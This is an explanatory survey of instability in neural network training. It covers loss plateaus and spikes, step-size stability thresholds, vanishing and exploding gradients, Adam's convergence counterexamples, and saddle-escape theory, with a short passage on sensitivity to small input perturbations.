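# Instability in neural networks: training plateaus, oscillation and sensitivity to small input changes

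## Training a network and the ways it goes wrong

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure starts with random values for these numbers and changes them a little at a time, over thousands or millions of steps, until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Neural networks classify images, transcribe speech and generate text. Researchers use the word "instability" for two different problems. The first occurs during training, which can stall, oscillate, jump or break down. The second is that even a network that trained smoothly can change its answer when its input changes very slightly.

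### Layers, weights and the loss

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) starts with the example of a network that classifies a colour picture of 100 × 100 pixels as "cat" or "dog". The network's input is a list of 30,000 numbers, three per pixel, which it processes in layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds an offset b to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear function f to each sum. A common choice for f replaces every negative number with zero. The outputs f(Wx + b), called activations, are the next layer's input. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single layer.

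Hanada builds a deliberately tiny network to classify handwritten digits, with 784 pixel values as input, two layers of four activations each, and ten outputs. It has 3,192 weights and 18 offsets, and it classifies more than 80% of the images correctly. Large language models have billions of weights and offsets. From here on, "weights", or w, includes the offsets.

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score, or logit, sₖ for each class k. Softmax turns the logits into positive probabilities that add up to one, pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, so it is zero for a fully confident right answer and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Its average over the examples is the loss L, which training is meant to reduce. In a language model, the classes are the possible next tokens (words or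 pieces of words), and the loss is usually measured in nats per token because the logarithm is natural.

### How the weights change

The gradient ∇L(w) is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent moves the other way:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ)

Here t is the step number and η is the learning rate, or step size. Backpropagation computes every slope by applying the chain rule from the last layer back to the first, which takes roughly as much computation as one forward and one backward pass through the network.

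A Taylor expansion shows why the update lowers the loss, and when it might not. Write g for the gradient and H for the matrix of second derivatives:

L(w − ηg) = L(w) − η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg + …

The term −η‖g‖² always reduces the loss. The next term grows with the square of η and depends on the curvature of the loss. Where the curvature along g is positive, a large enough step increases the loss. A very small η avoids this but makes training slow.

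Training can fail even on toy problems. Hanada trains a network with nine adjustable numbers to output 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Each attempt starts from random weights and runs for 100,000 steps at η = 0.05, and about one in every three or four succeeds.

Computing the gradient over all the training data at every step ("full batch") takes a lot of computation, so most training uses a mini-batch, a small sample of examples that changes from step to step. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the usual size as between 10 and 1,000 examples. The mini-batch gradient is a noisy estimate of the full-batch gradient, so the loss fluctuates even when nothing is wrong.

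Two refinements of the basic update come up constantly. Momentum replaces the current gradient with an accumulated one, here in the form that Google gives in its advice on debugging training:

uₜ₊₁ = γuₜ + ∇L(wₜ)
wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηuₜ₊₁

With a momentum coefficient of γ = 0.9, a constant slope eventually makes each step ten times as large as it would be without momentum, while the contributions of a slope that flips sign at every step largely cancel out.

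The other is Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced and which *Why Adam Can Beat SGD* (2026) still describes as widely used. It keeps two running averages for every weight:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ
vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²
wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + c)

The first moment m is an average of recent gradients. The second moment v is an average of their squares, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The hats mark a correction, m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ), needed because both averages start at zero. Without it, the default values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 would make the first step too long by a factor of 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2. Kingma and Ba found that leaving out the correction when β₂ is close to 1 often made training diverge.

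Because Adam divides the average gradient by its typical size, multiplying every gradient by a hundred leaves the step essentially unchanged, and each weight moves by roughly η at most. But at β₂ = 0.999 the second moment averages over roughly the last thousand steps, so when gradients suddenly change in size, the divisor is out of date for a while. Engineers who train language models often shorten this averaging period by lowering β₂. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, for example, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) used β₂ = 0.95, which corresponds to about twenty steps.

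### Curvature in a two-weight example

The matrix H in the expansion above is the Hessian. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest of them is the sharpness. A network with one weight in each of two layers and no nonlinear function is enough to see what these quantities do. Give it the input 1 and the target output 1, and half the squared error is

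L(w₁, w₂) = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, uses this loss as a small model of a spike.

A minimum is a point with no lower loss near it. Here the loss cannot go below zero, and it equals zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, so the minima form a curved valley. The curvature is zero along the valley floor and w₁² + w₂² across it, which is 2 at (1, 1) and just over 16 at (4, ¼). Both points give the same network output, but the largest stable step size is much smaller at (4, ¼), because plain gradient descent oscillates with growing amplitude wherever the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

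The gradient is also zero at (0, 0), but the loss there is ½ and the eigenvalues are +1 and −1. This point is a saddle, because the loss rises if the two weights move in opposite directions and falls if they move together. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the general test for a point with zero gradient. The point is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, and a saddle if some are positive and some are negative. With millions of weights, at least some eigenvalues are very likely to be negative, so saddles should be more common than minima.

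### What trouble looks like on a loss curve

A loss curve plots the loss against the training step. In a healthy run it falls steeply, then ever more slowly.

On a plateau, the loss curve stays nearly flat for a long stretch and then drops again. This happens in the two-weight network if training begins close to the saddle. With η = 0.1 and both weights starting at 0.01, the loss falls from 0.500 to 0.490 in the first 24 steps, then to about 0.002 by step 60. A flat activation function can also cause a plateau. The function tanh, once a popular choice for f, has a slope of only 0.0013 at 4, so a network barely trains when its inputs to tanh are far from zero. During a plateau, it is impossible to tell from the curve alone whether training has stalled or finished.

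An oscillating loss goes up and down from one step to the next. Mini-batch noise causes only some of this. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained with the full data set at every step, which removes mini-batch noise. The loss still rose and fell over short stretches while declining over long ones.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents the training of a family of language models with up to 375 billion weights, defines spikes as sharp, transient jumps in an otherwise smoothly decaying loss curve. Its detector compares each loss value with a rolling median over the preceding 1% of the run and adjusts for the curve's normal variation in that window. *K2-V2* (2025), on an earlier model, counts a point as a spike when its standardised deviation exceeds 5. The number of spikes found therefore depends partly on the detection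 method.

How long a loss spike lasts matters more than how high it rises. *COPUS* (2026), a study of batch sizes in language-model training, reports only spikes that recovered within a few steps without intervention. Longer spikes may require a rollback, in which engineers return the run to an earlier saved checkpoint. The K2-V2 team rolled back only for long spikes. After a rollback, engineers can't tell whether the spike would have recovered on its own.

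Divergence is instability from which training does not recover. Sometimes the loss becomes "not a number" because some quantity has overflowed. More often it climbs and stays high, so identifying divergence requires a threshold. Zhang and colleagues call a run diverged if its loss exceeds the lowest value so far by more than 0.5 nats per token for at least 600 consecutive steps. (A rise of 0.5 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens has fallen to about 61% of what it was.) They show four runs of the same 1.3-billion-weight model, on the same data mixture with 15% random noise, that differ only in the random seed. Two diverged, one spiked and recovered, and one was stable. Because a single run is weak evidence about whether a recipe is stable, they repeated each setting with 20 seeds.

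Measuring the loss too rarely can also hide instability. In one of Google's examples, a network's loss swings sharply for about the first twenty steps and then settles. On a plot with one point per thousand steps, the same run looks smooth.

Loss curves with the same shape can have different causes. A sharp jump can come from too large a step, but Google's course material on loss curves also lists a corrupted value in the input data and a burst of outliers in a badly shuffled batch. For oscillation, it suggests both lowering the learning rate and searching for bad training examples.

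### The other instability: a finished network and a changed input

Plateaus and oscillation occur during training, while the weights are changing. After training, the weights are fixed and only the input x varies. Instability then means that adding a tiny change δ to x changes the network's answer.

Training instability and sensitivity to input changes both involve the slopes of the loss, which backpropagation can compute with respect to either the weights or the input. Gradient descent uses the slopes with respect to the weights to reduce the loss. Someone looking for an adversarial perturbation, a small input change chosen to cause an error, can use the slopes with respect to the input to increase it. However, a smooth loss curve during training doesn't rule out high sensitivity to the input, and a curve full of spikes doesn't imply it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the two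 problems tend to occur together in practice.

"Tiny" needs a measure, and researchers mostly use one of two:

- the L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²), which is ordinary straight-line distance;
- the L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|, which is the largest change to any single number in the input.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest value of the norm that an experiment allows, so it means little unless the norm is also given. In the earlier example of a picture made of 30,000 numbers between 0 and 1, changing every number by 0.01 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of about 1.7. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives 1 in both norms. The one-number change is therefore smaller in L2 but a hundred times larger in L-infinity.

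### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about training comes in four kinds. Mathematical models establish cause and effect exactly, but only under their assumptions, and Cohen and colleagues complain that even theory written with deep learning in mind often assumes convexity (a loss without separate valleys or saddles) or retreats to simplified networks. Curvature measurements track the Hessian of a real network during training, but sharpness can move with the loss without driving it. Reproductions in small models let a researcher change one thing at a time and repeat the run with many seeds, but the same mechanism may not operate in a model a thousand times larger. Records of large runs come from the scale that matters, but such runs are too expensive to repeat, and the people in charge are trying to save the run rather than explain what went wrong. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026)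 notes that a remedy can stabilise training without identifying the mechanism behind the spikes, and Farid treats the cause of spikes in large runs as an open question.

Attack experiments are the basic tool for studying sensitivity to inputs. They can prove that a network fails by finding one successful perturbation within a set size limit, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such perturbation exists. This also limits tests of defences, which report robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under the strongest perturbation found. A better attack can only lower that figure. Tests outside the laboratory show whether a weakness persists with real cameras, lighting and users, but they seldom isolate the cause because so many conditions vary at once.

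## Theory of divergence: step size, depth and the optimizer

### When a step is too long

Gradient descent can fail even on a parabola in one weight, L(x) = ½Sx². The curvature is S everywhere and the gradient is Sx, so each update gives

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηSx(t) = (1 − ηS)x(t)

Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS, and the minimum is at x = 0. If ηS is below 1, x approaches the minimum from one side. If ηS is between 1 and 2, the multiplier is between −1 and 0, so x jumps back and forth across the minimum but still gets closer to it. If ηS is above 2, each step takes x farther from the minimum. The stability threshold is therefore S = 2/η.

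With S = 20, the largest stable learning rate is 0.1. At η = 0.09 the multiplier is −0.8, and 20 steps shrink x to about 1% of its starting value. At η = 0.11 the multiplier is −1.2, and the same number of steps makes x 38 times larger and the loss almost 1,500 times higher. On the same parabola, momentum raises the stability threshold for S from 2/η to 2(1 + γ)/η, or 3.8/η for γ = 0.9.

With more than one weight, a single learning rate applies to directions of different curvature, so the same run can oscillate in one direction and progress slowly in another. For example, L(x, y) = ½(20x² + 0.2y²) has a hundred times more curvature in x than in y. At η = 0.09, each step multiplies x by −0.8 and y by 0.982, so y takes 254 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value. A learning rate of η = 5 would bring y to zero in one step, but it would multiply x by −99. Even the best compromise, η ≈ 0.099,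 removes only 2% of y per step and multiplies x by −0.98.

Cohen and colleagues note that on any quadratic loss, the threshold 2/η applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. A starting point with no component in a steep direction avoids the oscillation, but random initialization has zero probability of producing one. A network's loss is approximately quadratic only near the current weights, and in practice the largest Hessian eigenvalue often exceeds 2/η without training diverging.

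Adam gives each weight its own step size, which helps when the steep and flat directions line up with individual weights. If a valley runs diagonally across two weights, both have gradients of similar size, so Adam can't scale the steep and flat directions separately.

### How depth shrinks or inflates the gradient

Let hₗ be the activations of layer l, and h₀ the network's input. The layer's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of its outputs with respect to its inputs, is Jₗ = DₗWₗ, where Wₗ holds the layer's weights and Dₗ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of its nonlinear function f. In a network of 20 layers, backpropagation multiplies all the Jacobians together:

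∂L/∂h₀ = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ … J₂₀ᵀ ∂L/∂h₂₀

The product of many factors is usually very large or very small. If each layer multiplies the gradient by 0.9, the product after 100 layers is about 0.00003. If each layer multiplies it by 1.1, the product is about 14,000. Researchers call these outcomes vanishing and exploding gradients.

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), makes vanishing gradients hard to avoid. Its slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is never more than 0.25. Over 20 layers, the slopes alone multiply the gradient by at most 0.25²⁰, or about 10⁻¹². Weights could compensate by scaling the gradient up fourfold at every layer, but large weights also tend to push z away from zero, and at z = 4 the slope is only 0.018. The last layers then train while the first hardly change. Adam fully corrects for small gradients only when they are much larger than its constant c, which is usually 10⁻⁸. A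 weight whose gradients are around 10⁻¹² moves by about η/10,000 per step.

Researchers first met the problem in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step, so a sequence of 100 symbols acts like a network of 100 layers. Hochreiter's diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* (1991), analysed how error signals vanish as they propagate backward. *Learning long-term dependencies with gradient descent is difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) showed that gradient-based learning gets harder as the span between a relevant input and its effect grows.

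*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) extended the 1994 analysis from a single hidden unit to whole weight matrices. If the slope of the activation function f never exceeds s, gradients vanish when the recurrent matrix stretches every vector by less than 1/s. They can explode only if it stretches some vectors by more than 1/s, and even then they may not. The limit 1/s is 1 for tanh and 4 for the sigmoid. The paper states the condition using the largest eigenvalue, but its proof bounds the matrix norm, which can be larger.

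They also use a linear example to connect depth to step size. A single weight w acts 50 times on an input of 1, so the output is w⁵⁰ and its slope with respect to w is 50w⁴⁹. If the loss is half the squared error and the output is already correct, the sharpness is the square of that slope. At w = 0.9 the sharpness is 0.08, and the largest stable learning rate is about 24. At w = 1.1 it is 28 million, and the largest stable learning rate is about 7 × 10⁻⁸, so a small change in w can make a safe learning rate unstable.

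### Remedies for vanishing and exploding gradients

Initialization can set the average factor per layer to 1. Consider one sum z = Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ over n inputs, with independent random weights of mean zero and variance v. The cross terms average out, which leaves

E[z²] = n v E[h²]

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes half of a symmetric distribution, so the next layer receives E[h²] = ½E[z²]. The mean square therefore changes by a factor of nv/2 per layer and stays constant if v = 2/n. The same calculation for the backward pass gives v = 2/m, where m is the number of outputs, so both conditions hold when layers have equal width. For a function with slope 1 near zero, such as tanh with small inputs, the factor ½ drops out and v = 1/n. Errors in v compound with depth. At v = 1/n, the mean square in a 50-layer ReLU network falls by a factor of 2⁵⁰, so typical activations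 are about 30 million times too small. The derivation describes only the first step, because training changes the weights.

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, h + F(h), which changes the Jacobian from F′ to I + F′, where I is the identity matrix. If F′ is tiny, the product of the layers' Jacobians stays close to the identity instead of vanishing. The LSTM, a recurrent network design from 1997, used a similar idea. Pascanu and colleagues describe its units as having a connection to themselves with a fixed weight of 1. Residual connections can still let the variance grow. If every branch F adds as much variance as it receives, the variance doubles at each layer and is about a million times larger after 20 layers. Scaling each branch's output by 1/√N in a network of N layers limits the variance's total growth to a factor of about 2.7.

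Normalization acts during training as well as at the start. A normalization layer subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation, so the next layer receives values of a standard size. *Machine Learning* (2025) similarly recommends centring a network's inputs and the values passed between layers on zero, and keeping their covariance similar. Normalization also affects stability by making the output independent of the scale of the weights W before the layer. Multiplying all of these weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged, so L(10W) = L(W). Differentiating once shows that the gradient at 10W is a tenth as large as at W, and differentiating again shows that the curvature is a hundredth as large. The gradient is also perpendicular to W, because rescaling W doesn't change the loss, so every plain gradient step makes W longer. Large steps lengthen W more, which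 reduces the curvature that made those steps unstable.

Gradient clipping limits the step directly. When the gradient g is longer than a threshold τ, Pascanu and colleagues rescale it to length τ without changing its direction. They picture the loss as a wide valley with one steep wall, where an unclipped step throws the weights far across the valley but a clipped step keeps them nearby. On character prediction, clipping lowered the test loss from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character. The training loss also fell, which suggests that clipping helped optimization rather than preventing overfitting.

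Gradient clipping does not restore convergence when η is too large. Suppose the gradient is clipped at 1 in the parabola with S = 20 and η = 0.11. Clipping has no effect near the minimum, so the distance from x to the minimum grows by a factor of 1.2 per step until it passes 0.05. After that, every step has length 0.11, and x jumps forever between two points on opposite sides of the minimum. The loss stays between 0.025 and 0.036, so it neither diverges nor reaches zero.

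Clipping also cannot restore a vanished gradient. Pascanu and colleagues trained recurrent networks to report the order of two symbols in a long sequence. On sequences longer than 20 steps, gradient descent failed with or without clipping. When they added a penalty on backward signals that shrank or grew, training succeeded every time on sequences of up to 200 steps.

Warm-up starts with a small learning rate and raises it over the first part of training, so the stability threshold 2/η starts high and falls. If warm-up is linear over 2,000 steps, the threshold at step 20 is 100 times its value at the end of warm-up. The high early threshold gives the weights time to leave a sharply curved starting region. With Adam, there is another reason to start slowly. On the first step its corrected averages are m̂ = g and v̂ = g², so almost every weight moves by the full η in a direction determined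 by a single mini-batch.

Large models usually combine several of these remedies. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) quotes the published settings for several language models. BERT's training used 10,000 steps of warm-up, GPT-3's used gradient-norm clipping at 1.0, and Llama 2's used both, with 2,000 steps of warm-up.

### A problem on which Adam picks the worst answer

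Kingma and Ba's paper on Adam included a convergence proof. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019; first published in 2018) identified an error in the proof and gave a counterexample with a single weight x between −1 and 1. The loss repeats in a cycle of three steps, Cx, −x and −x, with C greater than 2. The losses over a full cycle add up to (C − 2)x, so the best fixed choice is x = −1.

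They set β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²). For C = 3 that makes β₂ = 0.1, and Adam's divisor settles into a cycle of its own:

| Gradient | Divisor √v | Gradient divided by √v |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| −1 | 1.31 | −0.76 |
| −1 | 1.04 | −0.97 |

The right-hand column sums to −0.68. Adam subtracts these values, so x rises by 0.68η per cycle until it reaches +1, the worst point available. Only the large gradient points the right way, and Adam divides it by the largest number. Plain gradient descent moves x down by η per cycle and ends at −1.

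Reddi and colleagues then proved that for any fixed β₁ < √β₂ there is a sequence of losses on which Adam's average regret does not go to zero. Regret is the accumulated loss minus the loss the best fixed x would have incurred. Both common settings of (β₁, β₂), (0.9, 0.999) and (0.9, 0.95), satisfy that condition. Their fix, AMSGrad, divides by the largest second moment so far. In the example, all three gradients then have the same divisor, and x moves the right way. But Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found a gap in AMSGrad's proof too and repaired it. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) gives a simple non-convex problem on which AMSGrad can end at a local maximum. Heilman and Mohanty note that Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad.

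Adam works well in practice, even at settings that the theorem covers. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the order in which theOK problem and the settings are chosen. Reddi and colleagues fix β₁ and β₂ and then construct a problem on which Adam fails to converge, whereas an engineer starts with a problem and then tunes the settings. For a fixed problem with n mini-batches, Zhang and colleagues prove that Adam converges if β₂ is close enough to 1, β₁ < √β₂, and the learning rate decays as 1/√t. They assume that the gradient changes at a bounded rate and that the mini-batch gradients are not too large relative to the full gradient. They also construct a problem on which Adam diverges to infinity when β₁ and β₂ are both small.

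Zhang and colleagues guarantee only that the gradient approaches zero, which also happens at a saddle. If the mini-batch gradients differ even where the full gradient is zero, Adam reaches only a neighbourhood of such points, though the neighbourhood shrinks as β₂ approaches 1. The guarantee also depends on a decaying learning rate. *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* (2024) proves that Adam does not settle at any point if the learning rate stays away from zero. Finally, the proof requires 1 − β₂ to be below a bound that shrinks as 1/n⁵, where n is the number of mini-batches. With 1,000 mini-batches, the bound is of the order of 10⁻¹⁵, far below any value in use, although Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the exponent of five is tight.

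The theorem is more useful for showing which way to adjust β₂. Making batches smaller increases their number, so β₂ should be larger. Zhang and colleagues reproduce another group's experimental results that show this pattern in a language model with 1.2 billion weights, where the best β₂ was 0.999 at a batch size of 64 and 0.95 at 2,048 and above.

In July 2026, Heilman and Mohanty published a stronger counterexample to convergence. It covers every fixed β₁ and β₂ below 1, including β₁ ≥ √β₂, and also works for the newer optimizer Muon. It doesn't need huge gradients, because the repeating slopes are 2 + δ, −1 and −1 for some small δ > 0. The required δ depends on the settings. With Adam's defaults (0.9 and 0.999), their formulas show that the drift is in the wrong direction only if δ is below about 0.00005. The three slopes then almost cancel, and the average regret is at most about 0.00004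 per step. The theorem therefore rules out a universal convergence guarantee, but this failure is negligible at the default settings.

### Two players and no minimum

In all the examples so far there was a minimum to reach. Some training procedures instead have two sets of weights with opposite aims. The simplest case is the loss xy, where one player changes x to reduce it and the other changes y to increase it. If both move at once,

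x(t+1) = x(t) − ηy(t)
y(t+1) = y(t) + ηx(t)

Squaring and adding the updated values of x and y cancels the cross terms, so x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² per step. The pair (x, y) spirals outward from the balance point (0, 0), and its distance from that point grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) per step. At η = 0.1, the distance is 1.6 times its starting value after 100 steps and 145 times after 1,000.

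Unlike the parabola, this game has no safe learning rate. A smaller η slows the spiral but never reverses it. If the players take turns, so that y's update uses the new x, the orbit stays bounded for η below 2 but still never reaches the centre. Adding curvature for each player restores a threshold. With the loss ½λx² + xy − ½λy², simultaneous steps converge when η < 2λ/(1 + λ²).

A practical example is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. Each network's progress changes the other's loss, so training can oscillate even when neither learning rate is above a curvature threshold. Zhang and colleagues note that GAN researchers often set Adam's β₁ to 0.5 rather than 0.9. The lower value reduces the influence of older gradients on each update. The loss xy shows only the rotation, whereas real GAN losses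 also have curvature, so the spiral doesn't prove that every GAN diverges.

### Theorems on missing the optimum

Even with a single loss and a well-chosen step size, training can start in a place it cannot leave. Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2020) study fully connected ReLU networks in *Non-convergence of stochastic gradient descent in the training of deep neural networks*. Suppose every weight and bias in one hidden layer after the first starts out negative. The layer's inputs come from a ReLU and are never negative, so its outputs are all zero and the network gives the same answer to every input. Small changes to the layer's weights don't affect that answer, so their gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the layer's outputs at zero.

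If a network has depth D and maximum width W, and each number is negative with probability p, the chance of such a start is at least

1 − (1 − p^(W(W+1)))^(D−2)

With p = ½, width 2 and depth 100, the bound is 79%, and ten random restarts have a 9% chance of all failing. At width 10, the bound drops to about 10⁻³¹. Cheridito and colleagues therefore prove that training fails for networks whose depth grows much faster than their width, unless the number of restarts also grows fast enough. This mechanism almost never affects networks of ordinary proportions. The theorem also doesn't cover networks with residual connections, which would carry the signal around a dead layer.

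*Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) extends the result to Adam, momentum, AMSGrad and several other methods. It assumes that the activation function has a flat stretch, as ReLU does, that the starting weights are suitably random, and that the best prediction depends on the input. Under these conditions, there is a positive probability that the risk, meaning the expected loss over the whole data distribution, stays above its lowest possible value at every step. The learning-rate schedule makes no difference, because a dead layer has no gradient to scale. The paper describes this conclusion as rather weak, since a positive probability can be tiny, but shows that the probability approaches 1 for sufficiently deep networks.

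*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) proves that the probability that training fails to reach the lowest loss approaches 1 as networks get wider. According to Do and colleagues, the proof essentially assumes that no network can represent the target function exactly, and it is not yet clear how to check this assumption for a given problem.

These theorems are compatible with the success of trained networks because they are about reaching the exact optimum. A network can miss it slightly and still classify images or predict text well, and proving that the gap is above zero doesn't show that it is large.

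## Theory of plateaus: solvable models

A network that is far from its best loss may simply be slow to get there. In a few simple models, researchers can calculate how long a plateau lasts.

### The wait near zero

Take the two-weight network from the first section, with loss ½(ab − 1)², and start both weights at a small value ε. (In later sections ε is the perturbation budget, but here it is a starting size.) With small steps, gradient descent closely follows a smooth path called gradient flow, on which one unit of time corresponds to 1/η steps. The flow is a′ = b(1 − ab) and b′ = a(1 − ab), so the weights stay equal, and their product u = ab obeys

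u′ = 2u(1 − u)

The product u grows exponentially at first and reaches one half after a time of almost exactly ln(1/ε), which is 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 9.2 for ε = 0.0001. The climb from u = 0.1 to u = 0.9 takes 2.2 in both cases, so a smaller ε lengthens the plateau without making the drop in loss more gradual.

A third layer makes the wait far longer. If all three weights equal w, then w′ = w²(1 − w³), and the product reaches one half after a time of about 1/ε − 0.85, which is 99 for ε = 0.01 and 9,999 for ε = 0.0001. Near zero, the two-layer loss is roughly ½ − ab, which has a curvature of −1 in one direction, so the weights can grow exponentially. The three-layer loss is roughly ½ − abc, and its Hessian is zero at the origin even though the loss decreases in some directions.

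These times apply to plain gradient descent. Adam would move each weight in this chain by about η per step from the start, as long as the gradients were well above its constant c.

### One singular value at a time

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2014) studied linear networks with many inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition splits the relation between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each with a strength s called a singular value. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the two weight matrices start out aligned with these patterns, the network learns each pattern independently. The learned strength u of a pattern starts at a small value ε², grows according to u′ = 2u(s − u), and reaches s/2 after a time of about (1/(2s)) ln(s/ε²).

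With ε = 0.01, patterns of strength 3, 1 and 0.3 reach their halfway points at times 1.7, 4.6 and 13.3. The loss falls in three stages, by 4.5, 0.5 and 0.045, with a plateau before each drop. If training stopped at time 8, the network would have learned only about 4% of the weakest pattern, and the flat loss curve would give no sign of another drop.

### An escape law for deep nonlinear networks

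*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) extends the calculation to networks with smooth nonlinear functions. Its networks start with the first r layers at scale ε and the others at scale one. The time to leave the saddle at the origin depends on r and on the signal strength Γ = ‖E[yx]‖, the length of the vector of average products of the target y with each input.

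| Layers that start small (r) | Escape time, up to a constant | Wait in the one-weight-per-layer chain, ε = 0.01 | Same, ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/Γ | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | ln(1/ε)/Γ | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 1/(Γε) | 99 | 9,999 |
| 4 | 1/(Γε²) | 5,000 | 50 million |

The two right-hand columns are for linear chains in which every layer starts at ε and the target is 1. In the theorem, the total depth of the network affects only the constant. For example, a 20-layer network with two small layers has a logarithmic wait.

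The proof relies on the layers growing together. In a linear network, gradient flow preserves the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers. With a nonlinear function f, the difference changes by an amount that depends on zf′(z) − f(z). For tanh, that expression is about −⅔z³, or −0.0007 at z = 0.1. The small layers therefore all grow nearly in step near the saddle, and the network behaves like the chain.

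The theorem has several conditions:

- The network is fully connected, has a single output, and follows gradient flow on squared loss.
- Its nonlinear function is smooth and passes through zero with a positive slope. This includes tanh but excludes ReLU.
- The inputs have mean zero and well-behaved moments.
- The starting weights already have a small positive overlap with the target.
- Γ is not zero.

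The last condition excludes some simple problems. One is the task from the first section in which the output is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. If the inputs and outputs are coded as ±1, the target is uncorrelated with each input, so Γ is zero and any escape happens on a different timescale.

To test the law, Rawal and DeWeese fitted its unknown constant at one value of ε for each r from 1 to 6, then predicted the escape times at the other values. The predictions closely matched the measured times. They also fitted the constant to a single run on inputs from MNIST (handwritten digits) and used it to predict the timing on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The predictions remained accurate under ordinary gradient descent and mini-batches. Because these experiments deliberately used small initial weights, they support the law where its conditions apply but don't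 show that plateaus in ordinary training have this cause.

The law also covers targets that combine several features, each a nonlinear function of one direction in the input. Rawal and DeWeese prove that these features leave the first saddle together. Near zero the network is almost linear, and with a single output the target's correlation with the input is one vector, no matter how many features contribute to it. If two features have perpendicular directions, equal input variance and strengths of 3 and 1, the network's overlaps with them grow in a ratio of about 3 to 1 throughout the escape. By contrast, a linear network with two outputs and singular values of 3 and 1 would learn them at different times, as described above.

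Features can also cancel each other. As two equally strong features rotate towards opposite directions, Γ shrinks and the plateau lasts longer, even though neither feature weakens. In one comparison, predictions based on Γ were off by 0.8% on average, compared with 49% for predictions based on the sum of the features' individual strengths.

### From one saddle to the next

After leaving the first saddle, a network may approach another. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) described this sequence for linear networks with very small initial weights. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) summarises it as a greedy search. The weights first grow along a rank-one direction, meaning each weight matrix has essentially one nonzero singular value. They then approach the best rank-one fit. If that fit isn't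 good enough, it is another saddle, and the loss stays flat until a second direction grows.

According to Rawal and DeWeese, two other accounts extend the idea to nonlinear networks. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) divides the training of two-layer networks into slow phases, in which hidden units turn towards useful directions, and fast phases, in which their weights grow. This division predicts the order, timing and size of the drops. *Saddle-to-saddle dynamics explains a simplicity bias across neural network architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) attributes the stages to motion between invariant manifolds, which are sets of weights that training cannot leave once it is exactly on them. It applies the same framework to linear, ReLU, convolutional and attention networks.

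For deep ReLU networks, only the first escape has a detailed theory. Bantzis and colleagues prove that in the fastest escape direction, the largest singular value in layer ℓ exceeds the others by a factor of at least a constant times ℓ^(1/4). Doubling this guaranteed factor requires a layer 16 times deeper. The early layers can have higher rank. For eight points on a circle with alternating labels, the best rank-one direction has an escape speed of 0.414, but a direction with a rank-two first layer reaches 0.5. In experiments on this example, wider networks found the faster direction more often.

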